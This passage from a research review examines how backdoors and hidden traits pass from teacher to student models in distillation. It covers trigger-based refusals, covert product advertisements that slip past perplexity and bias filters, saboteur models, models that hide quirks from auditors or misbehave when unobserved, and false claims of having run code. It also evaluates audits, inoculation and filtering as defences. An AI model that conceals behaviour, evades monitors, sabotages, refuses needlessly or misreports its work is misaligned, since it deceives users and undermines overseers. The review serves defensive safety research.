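| Regard | Share of positive answers | 19.0% | 3.1% |
| Honest | Hurtful wording | 0.008 | 0.006 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Filters treat high perplexity as suspicious, but the doctored examples had lower perplexity than the clean ones, so a perplexity filter would have removed clean examples first. The size of the gap may be partly due to the experiment's design, because Gemma2-27B both wrote the doctored answers and calculated the perplexities, and a model usually assigns high probability to its own writing. The gap could be much smaller in a distillation set, where the teacher writes every answer.

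Finally, the researchers used another model, Qwen2-32B, to score examples from 1 to 10 for bias of any kind. The doctored summaries scored low, much like clean examples from other tasks. This was a demanding test, since the researchers had already revised the doctored answers to lower their bias scores from a smaller Qwen model. But a simpler explanation for the result is that most people wouldn't call a polite recommendation to try another shop biased, so a judge looking for bias has little reason to flag it.

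### Exact wording and meaning

A scoring rule can also be too specific. Mansurov and colleagues first measured their refusal backdoor by searching each response for the teacher's exact refusal sentence. The result was 0.0% for every student, trigger and distillation method. They then used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response explicitly refused the request, and found that one student refused 85.5% of the time.

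These students had trained on number lists and ordinary answers, so they had never seen the sentence and refused in their own words. Some claimed not to understand the question, especially after the common-word trigger, which made the request ungrammatical. Others said they lacked the capability, or treated a harmless request as sensitive. One declined to design an algorithm for predicting sales trends, as if writing code were forbidden. Ignoring capitals and punctuation when searching for the sentence did not help. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" caught more refusals, but still missed some and wrongly flagged normal answers.

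The judge's figures look reliable enough to support this conclusion. The judge and the word search agreed to within one percentage point on the teachers, which repeated the sentence almost exactly. The judge also matched human labels in 49 of 50 randomly chosen cases. A sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of around 10%, but such an error rate could not explain a gap of 85 points. However, the judge was instructed to count only explicit refusals, so a student that responded to the trigger with nonsense or an evasive answer would have looked normal.

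Exact wording is a better guide to whether a behaviour has transferred when the distillation set contains the words, because a student that receives only a tendency, through the teacher's probabilities, has no wording to copy. The broad Gibble student had seen the brand name in thousands of its teacher's answers, the scoped student had seen it in hundreds, and Sumit and colleagues' students had seen the fixed refusal.

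A judge that looks for meaning can make the opposite mistake. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, a catalogue of unexpected model behaviour, describe an early self-harm judge that flagged advice about applying ice to the skin. They gave the judge a series of yes-or-no questions for each behaviour and revised the questions until its decisions consistently matched a person's. This was particularly important because they were searching for prompts automatically, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts will collect the judge's mistakes along with real misbehaviour.

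### How hard a task-scoped behaviour is to find

A task-scoped behaviour is easier to find than these failures may suggest. Three prompts per task are enough to reveal the Gibble advertisement 98.8% of the time, provided the grader recognises it, and most developers can afford to run the 4,848 prompts this takes in total. Chaudhari and colleagues accept that a judge told about the specific bias could find the doctored examples. Since a developer will rarely know the bias in advance, they propose writing rules for each task. For example, a summary of a product review should not suggest other products, and code should import only libraries on an approved list. They intended these rules for screening training data and did not test them, but developers could also use them to grade a student's answers.

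The optimistic view is largely right about the advertisement, the phishing link and the unverified library, since each breaks a rule that someone could have written without knowing about the attack. It is less convincing for the children's poems, because a poem set in Texas breaks no sensible rule. The poisoned student set 89.0% of its poems in the United States, compared with 0.3% for the clean student. A grader would almost certainly notice this difference when comparing a hundred poems from each student, but cannot notice it when reading one poem at a time.

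Even a general detector can be useful when testers compare groups of answers. In the table above, the share of answers with negative regard scores fell from 61.4% to 32.9% once the answers included an advertisement. A filter for negative text would therefore flag fewer of the answers with advertisements. But if the student's advertisements had the same effect and appeared in 76.9% of its summaries, its share of negative summaries would be about 22 points below a clean student's. With 100 summaries from each student, that difference is more than three standard errors, and a tester could find it without knowing anything about Gibble.

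This comparison requires a clean student and still requires prompts from the affected task. A list of tasks may not be enough to find those prompts. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on poisoned fish recipes, its misconduct spread to other subjects connected with the sea, a category few testers would have thought to list. Even a complete list of tasks would not include a rare trigger. The optimistic view therefore holds for behaviours that appear often in a recognisable task and can be described by a rule or a comparison, but not for scoped behaviours in general.

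### Testing the wrong model

A developer who relies on tests of the teacher, perhaps because someone else has already carried them out, may also miss problems that appear only in the student. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in image models, a backdoor can lie dormant in a teacher and become active in its student, even when the distillation data are clean.

Testing the teacher can be misleading even when nobody has designed a behaviour this way. In the broad Gibble experiment with a Qwen2-14B teacher and a Gemma2-2B student, the teacher advertised in 1.6% of its answers on unseen tasks and the student in 46.8%. A test of twenty random prompts from those tasks would miss the teacher's advertising 72% of the time, but would almost never miss the student's. The teacher can also look worse than the student, since several of the backdoors in De Muri and colleagues'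 teachers did not reach their students. Testing the teacher can suggest what to look for, but evaluators need to test the finished student, with the system prompt it will run under, to find out how it behaves.

### What automated audits have found

Auditors increasingly use other models to write the test prompts and read the responses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success so far, an audit of two benign models and three that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The saboteurs did not hide their misconduct, and the researchers had not trained them to. Three detections out of three are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 37%, so the result is encouraging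 but doesn't show how often such an audit would fail.

Automated search can find much narrower behaviours. Chowdhury and colleagues used two methods, one that gradually changed prompts to bring out a chosen behaviour and one that generated and tested prompts in bulk. They found more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models. In one that resembles the French backdoor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to a question in English about whether to throw someone off an overcrowded lifeboat. The researchers do not know why. Some behaviours appeared in only 1% of responses to the prompts that produced them, so a tester who ran such a prompt once would usually see a normal answer.

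The number of discoveries does not show how many behaviours the search missed. The catalogue covers only behaviours that a single user message can bring out, and an implanted trigger could be as hard for an automated search to guess as for a person. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find behaviours too rare to matter in practice. The auditor should therefore estimate how often users will send similar prompts before deciding how serious a discovery is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found, using 56 models with implanted behaviours, that results also depend on how the model acquired its behaviour.

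In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a case in which their prompting attacks failed to expose hidden behaviour. They trained five Qwen3-8B models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One model, for example, left out obvious dangers, and another stopped partway through its task. Five control models were trained with the same system prompts but always behaved well. The researchers then tried ten prompting attacks, such as supplying the opening words of a bad answer or asking the model to play a character. They sampled 100 responses per model for each attack, and the hidden behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the two groups.

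Their alternative was to measure how easily a model learns the behaviour. They fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples with no trigger, updating only a small, randomly chosen share of the parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it everywhere. If $e_p$ is the model's score for the behaviour after training a share $p$ of the parameters, and $e_1$ its score after training all of them, the measure is

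$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}.$$

With 5% of the parameters trainable, all five models scored higher for their hidden behaviour than their controls did. Neither a model nor its control learned the behaviour when too few parameters were trainable, and both learned it when too many were. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples related to the hidden behaviour but not exactly matching it.

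It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had implanted. The search behind *WeirdChat* had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but no prompts that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adjustable parameters trained, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both other behaviours.

This approach could suit a distilled student whose trigger is unknown. A developer who suspected a refusal backdoor could train the student and a clean student on examples of needless refusals, and see which learned faster. But Kane and colleagues did not test distilled students, and distillation might change how quickly a model learns for other reasons. The auditor also has to guess the behaviour, and a positive result does not reveal the trigger. The researchers have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses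 a behaviour. In one test without control models, none of the five models readily learned to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already did so under its trigger.

After a model is released, users send it kinds of prompts that no tester thought of. OpenAI uses AI models to review millions of conversations for misconduct. It found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. In the illustrative Gibble example, a million single-prompt conversations would contain about 480 advertisements. But a user who didn't notice the advertisement, or who welcomed the suggestion, would have no reason to become annoyed. Reviewers who looked only at conversations in which the user's mood worsened could therefore miss most of the 480.

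## Reducing transfer and auditing the student

A developer can try to keep an unwanted behaviour out of a student by changing the distillation set, the student's base model or the way it trains. After training, the developer can also examine the student for evidence about its teacher. Researchers have tested most of these measures on broad traits, such as a preference for owls, and far fewer on task-scoped behaviours or triggers. This matters because a measure that suppresses a broad behaviour can leave it active when a trigger is present. Earlier defences against backdoored teachers, such as a 2024 feature-variance method that Chaudhari and colleagues cite, came from work on image or text classifiers.

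### Rules for acceptable answers

Chaudhari and colleagues proposed but did not test task-specific rules for the teacher's training data. A judge model could also check each of the teacher's answers against the rules for that task, and a person could review any answers it flagged.

A visible behaviour may be easier to find in the teacher's answers than in its training data. In the scoped Gibble experiment, the advertisement appeared in 25 of the teacher's training examples and roughly 347 of its answers. But a judge used to filter those answers would have to be very accurate. If it caught 90% of the advertisements, about 35 would remain, and the teacher had learned to advertise from only 25. However, the student would also have about 150 ordinary review summaries to learn from, which the teacher apparently lacked.

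The main drawback is the labour involved. Someone has to write rules for every task, and a judge that wrongly flags 1% of a million answers leaves 10,000 for people to read. An attacker who knows the rules can also choose a behaviour that they permit.

Rules work well for task-scoped behaviours that are visible in the answers. They might also expose some backdoors, since a rule against refusing harmless requests would flag the refusals that "tq" triggers, even if nobody knew about the trigger. But rules cannot detect a trait carried by text that breaks none of them.

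### Removing suspect prompts and answers

A developer who knows the trigger can remove the prompts that contain it. Sumit and colleagues' student models did not learn to react to "tq" when their distillation set contained no triggered prompts. Those prompts made up only 5% of the usual set, so removing them would lose little data. The developer could also keep them and have a different model write the answers. If the trigger is made of common words, filtering it out would also remove many ordinary prompts.

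Removing suspicious answers has worked badly for broad traits. Filtering did not stop the destructive habit in Dang and colleagues' agent plans. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, report a similar result for ordinary chat in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They instructed a teacher to love owls, wolves or elephants, then removed every answer that contained the animal's name or any of 20 related words, as well as answers that a judge model flagged. The student still named the teacher's animal as its favourite 34% of the time, up from 1% before distillation.

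A developer who already suspects a particular trait can also use the preference gap to choose examples. Liu and colleagues sorted number lists by this gap, split them into six equal groups, and trained a student on each. Qwen students trained on the lower groups had a much weaker preference for owls, while with Llama only the top group produced a noticeably stronger preference. Dropping the examples with the largest gaps could therefore help, but it discards data and depends on guessing the trait correctly.

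### A student from a different base model

Using a different base model for the student than for the teacher largely blocks traits carried by number lists, but it protects less well when the teacher writes ordinary text. Prasanna and colleagues used a Qwen3-30B-A3B teacher and a Llama-3.3-70B student in their animal experiment, so the rise from 1% to 34% happened across model families. They also cite Draganov and colleagues (2026), who found that dispositions and even backdoors could cross families and survive filtering.

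Using a different base model for the student than for the teacher does not protect against visible demonstrations either, as the Gibble advertisement showed. It can also make logit-based distillation harder, because the two models may not share a vocabulary. The measure is therefore most useful against subtle broad traits, and a developer should still test the student for them.

### What reducing transfer costs in skill

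In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, training on text instead of probabilities reduced the transfer of refusal backdoors. Prasanna and colleagues saw a similar difference with hidden behaviours that had no simple trigger string. These behaviours transferred more slowly and less completely through text, especially when they rarely appeared in the teacher's answers. However, training on text also discards the extra information in the probabilities.

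Prasanna and colleagues measured how several other changes affected both an unwanted trait and a useful skill. The distillation set for their animal experiment was 60% chat and 40% olympiad mathematics problems, and the student trained on 16,000 answers. The table gives averages over the three animals.

| Distillation set | Names the teacher's animal | Maths accuracy | Maths gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
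| None (original student) | 1% | 40% | – |
| 16,000 answers, read once | 34% | 77% | 100% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 22% | 78% | All |
| Answers paraphrased in sections | 11% | 73% | About 90% |
| Answers paraphrased as a whole | 5% | 53% | About 35% |
| 1,000 answers, read 16 times | 2% | About the same as the standard method | About 100% |

Paraphrasing whole answers removed most of the trait but also much of the skill, partly because the paraphrases often shortened long solutions. Replacing 5% to 20% of the teacher's answers with the original student's own answers reduced both the trait and the skill, and the trade-off between them was no better than with the standard method.

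Repeating fewer answers gave the best result in the table. The researchers are not sure why, but they plausibly suggest that the student memorises particular wordings instead of picking up a faint pattern across many examples. Repetition alone does not prevent transfer, since the students with the French backdoor were trained on about 90,000 number lists 16 times. The small number of different examples probably matters more.

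Training on a random sample of 1,000 prompts would give little protection against a visible backdoor. If 5% of the prompts contain a trigger, the sample will still contain about 50 of them, and the student will train on each one 16 times. The result also does not show that 1,000 examples are enough for other skills. Mathematics may need fewer examples because the teacher's solutions spell out the method.

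The trait is also a weak stand-in for misalignment. Prasanna and colleagues chose an animal preference because the misaligned teachers they trained had lost too much mathematical ability to pass any on. They acknowledge that the student may have become more likely to mention the animal without acquiring anything like a preference for it. The skill measure is more reliable, because about 15% of the improvement came from putting answers in the required format and the rest reflected better mathematics.

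The choice of prompts also affected transfer. Mathematics problems alone transferred little of the animal preference, so the researchers added chat to make the effect large enough to study. A developer who only needs a mathematics model might avoid much of the problem by leaving out open-ended chat.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that leaves the training answers unchanged. The developer gives the training examples a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes that prompt when the model goes into use. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without it, but still often wrote in capitals.

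A simple reason for this is that the text loss pushes up the score of each training token with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.001, the push is 0.999. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1, so training puts much less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

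To test this explanation, Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. In later training, "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

Inoculation can reduce broad traits. Tan and colleagues trained models on three datasets that normally cause emergent misalignment, using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced misconduct on unrelated questions, but without the prompt the models still showed the narrow behaviour they had trained on, such as writing insecure code.

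Inoculation can also work against a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. Tan and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 of secure code without it. Training with a prompt that described the model as behaving unusually when the user's message contained "an unusual token" greatly weakened the backdoor. Prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less effective. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning without a teacher. The models were tested with neutral system prompts, so the backdoor might still work under others.

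In distillation, Prasanna and colleagues found that inoculation reduced the animal preference without a meaningful loss of mathematical skill, but only if the prompt was specific enough. Telling the student that it loved animals in general reduced the preference less than telling it that it loved the animal the teacher preferred. A developer who does not know what the teacher might pass on will find it hard to write a prompt that specific.

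A more serious problem is that inoculation can turn a broad behaviour into a triggered one. In their work on conditional misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against misconduct learned from three datasets. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved under the inoculation prompt. Harmless system prompts with a similar form also brought the misconduct back, even when they meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt. The effect was weaker, but did not disappear, when the model had written its own training answers or when those answers included reasoning. Ordinary text-based distillation is the less favourable case because the teacher writes the student's training answers.

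*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) calls such effects "surprising backdoors" and proposes an alternative to the prompt that produces fewer of them. A tester can measure these backdoors as they would other triggers, by comparing the suspect system prompt with a neutral one and correcting for the base model. The test prompts should include direct requests for the trait, negations of those requests, and harmless sentences that share their key words. A developer who has used inoculation should run all of these, since a test with only the normal system prompt could miss the backdoors.

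Adding clean examples to the training set can reduce leakage. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied training sets in which 95% of the examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted behaviour. They put the inoculation prompt on those examples and various ordinary prompts on the clean 5%, then repeated the clean examples to make up a quarter of the training. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this produced less leakage than ordinary inoculation and, on average, kept more of the wanted behaviour.

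Mistakenly treating a bad example as clean increased leakage substantially, but putting the inoculation prompt on a clean example had little effect. When a developer is unsure about an example, it is therefore safer to inoculate it. But these were also fine-tuning experiments without a teacher. When a trait passes through harmless-looking text, the developer may be unable to tell which of the teacher's answers are clean and may need to get clean examples from another source.

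Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained the model to show the remaining misbehaviour only when the inoculation prompt contained a password. The model misbehaved much less when the password was wrong. The developer could then delete the password from users' requests, but the model would still contain a working backdoor.

### Penalising drift during training

Liu and colleagues tried to stop a known trait from building up by adding a penalty to the training loss. Before training, they choose a fixed set of answers whose probabilities reveal whether a model is moving towards the trait. A weighted sum of the changes in their log-probabilities gives the drift, $\delta$. The new loss is

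$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\left[\max(0,\delta-h)^2+\max(0,l-\delta)^2\right],$$

where $l$ and $h$ are the lower and upper limits on drift, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the limits are −0.2 and 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 1. A drift of 0.1 costs nothing, while a drift of 1.6 adds 1.96 to the loss. The student can otherwise learn normally, which is why the researchers call the method corridor regularisation.

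In Qwen students trained on number lists from a malicious teacher, the penalty reduced malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points on the latter, so the protection varied between runs. A preference for whales fell from 48.1% to 0.3%, but a preference for dogs fell only from 28.9% to 13.6%, close to the original model's 10.3%.

The method lowered Qwen's accuracy on the number task by at most 0.14 percentage points. Llama students in the animal experiments lost 3.5 to 4.3 points. A more general penalty, which kept the whole model close to its starting point, reduced malicious answers by a similar amount but lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 12 points. These losses were measured on continuing lists of numbers, and skills that matter to users could decline more or less.

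All these tests involved broad traits that the researchers already knew about. The penalty might miss a triggered behaviour, because $\delta$ measures the student's answers under its default prompt. Adding the trigger to the test answers could help, but a developer who knew the trigger could also search the distillation set directly. Liu and colleagues also warn that, during longer training, the student could acquire a trait without moving along the direction they monitor.

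### Further training on good answers

More training may not remove all the misconduct from a finished student. In a test without distillation, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original code tasks. Further training may still be worthwhile because it reduces misconduct on ordinary prompts. But before concluding that it has worked, the developer should repeat the tests the student originally failed, with cues from the distillation set.

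### The student as evidence about its teacher

Prasanna and colleagues also used distillation to audit a teacher. A capable model with harmful aims might recognise safety tests and behave well on them. If a student learned the harmful behaviour but not the ability or tendency to hide it, the student would be easier to audit, and its answers would provide evidence about the teacher.

No available model reliably evades audits in this way, so the researchers studied a simpler case using 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B from AuditBench, the collection of models with implanted behaviours. Each version has a hidden quirk, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. AuditBench's developers implanted each quirk using documents that describe a fictional model with that quirk, then trained the version not to admit it.

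Each model wrote answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. The student, which started as the original Llama model, then learned to match that model's 20 highest token probabilities at each position. At 35 points during training, the researchers asked the student 50 questions, four times each, including what made it different from other assistants. They used three system prompts that varied in how strongly they encouraged disclosure. A judge model counted an answer as a confession if it described the quirk.

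| System prompt | Teacher | Teacher, expected best of 35 tests | Student, best of 35 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a name | 4.4% | 6.1% | 16.1% |
| Mentions a secret goal and asks for openness | 6.9% | 9.5% | 40.2% |
| Demands the goal and forbids denial | 21.8% | 26.3% | 64.7% |

The student's figures are the highest from 35 checkpoints, so the student had more chances than the teacher to score high by luck. To correct for this, the third column shows the highest of 35 scores obtained by resampling the teacher's answers. The extra chances explain only a small part of the difference between student and teacher.

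An auditor who tests only the finished student, and not intermediate checkpoints, could miss the clearest evidence, because some students confessed more often early in training than later. Perhaps they learned the quirk before they learned to conceal it. This pattern largely disappeared when the teachers had no training in concealment. But testing every checkpoint takes 7,000 answers per system prompt, and someone who doesn't know the quirk has no simple way to choose the most informative checkpoint.

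To check whether distillation itself produced confessions, the researchers trained a student on answers from a teacher with no implanted quirk. Under the most demanding prompt, for 12 of the 14 quirks, the student appeared to confess at most 1.5% of the time. The rate was 16.5% for both self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment, compared with 97% and 100% for students whose teachers had those quirks. The original Llama model already gave some answers that resembled confessions, so most of the false confessions came from the prompt.

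The researchers also tested whether the students had simply read about the quirks or seen them in the teacher's answers. A judge model flagged every answer that showed the quirk, from about 0.01% of answers for one teacher to more than 80% for another. Removing the flagged answers did not significantly change the students' confession rates. The students here trained only on text, since the teacher's probabilities could have revealed examples that the filter had removed. One quirk, becoming more cheerful as a conversation continued, could not appear in the single-turn training data. The student of the teacher with this quirk still confessed more than 80% of the time under the most demanding prompt, compared with 22.5% for the teacher.

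An auditor would not normally know which quirk to look for. When a model without that information read three answers given under the most demanding prompt, it identified at least the topic of the quirk in 78% of attempts for the students and 38% for the teachers. But with 50 answers, it described the exact quirk more often for the teachers (62%) than for the students (49%). Students often revealed the topic without the condition. For example, one teacher gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, while its student described being positive towards AI safety researchers in general. Auditors can therefore use a confession to decide what to test, but it is poor evidence of a behaviour's scope.

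False alarms are also common. After reading 50 answers from the ordinary teacher's student, the auditor correctly concluded in only 18% of attempts that the student had no hidden quirk. The demanding prompt told the student to name a goal, so it invented vague ones, such as keeping users engaged. An auditor should compare the suspect's student with a student of an ordinary teacher and look for specific claims that recur. The researchers scored the confessions but did not measure how often the students acted on them, so a confession does not replace a test of the behaviour.

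### When the student reveals less than its teacher

The method worked much less well with a smaller student from a different base. Llama-3.1-8B students confessed 18% of the time under the most demanding prompt, slightly less than the teachers' 22%. A 70B student that shared the teacher's base but had different later training reached 63%. The best student may therefore be an earlier version of the teacher. A company can use earlier versions of its own models, but a developer who distils somebody else's teacher often has no such version. Even an earlier version of a very capable teacher might be able to evade an audit.

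Results were also weak for AuditBench models trained to conceal their quirks with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from answers labelled as good or bad. Under the most demanding prompt, the confession rate was 0.3% for these teachers and 7% for their students. KTO may have taught concealment more effectively, or it may have damaged the models' ability to describe their quirks. Prasanna and colleagues favour the second explanation. A tool that translates internal activations into text named the quirk in 32% to 41% of tests on the other teachers, but in only 5% to 6% of tests on those trained with KTO.

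The same tool's results on the teachers correlated with their students' confession rates at 0.60 to 0.89, depending on the system prompt. If the tool can already find the quirk inside the teacher, training a student may add little. The researchers consider both techniques too new to say which is better.

### Backdoors the teacher cannot describe

A student is unlikely to confess to a backdoor that its teacher cannot describe. Some AuditBench quirks were conditional, so a narrow scope does not by itself prevent a confession. But those teachers were trained on documents that described their behaviour, whereas a backdoored model may have been trained only on examples of a trigger and a response.

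The backdoor also has to reach the student. Prasanna and colleagues distilled a backdoored teacher on data that never triggered the backdoor, and it did not transfer. Dubiński and colleagues' French backdoor did transfer without its trigger, but they stress that this depends on the exact set-up. Even the students that acquired it would have needed a further ability to describe the conditions under which they replied in French.

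There is some evidence that backdoored models can partly describe their backdoors. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models answered yes when asked whether their behaviour depended on an unusual feature of the user's message. An auditor could ask a student the same question, but a positive answer would not identify the trigger, and it is unclear whether distillation would preserve this ability. A negative answer is therefore weak evidence that the teacher has no backdoor.
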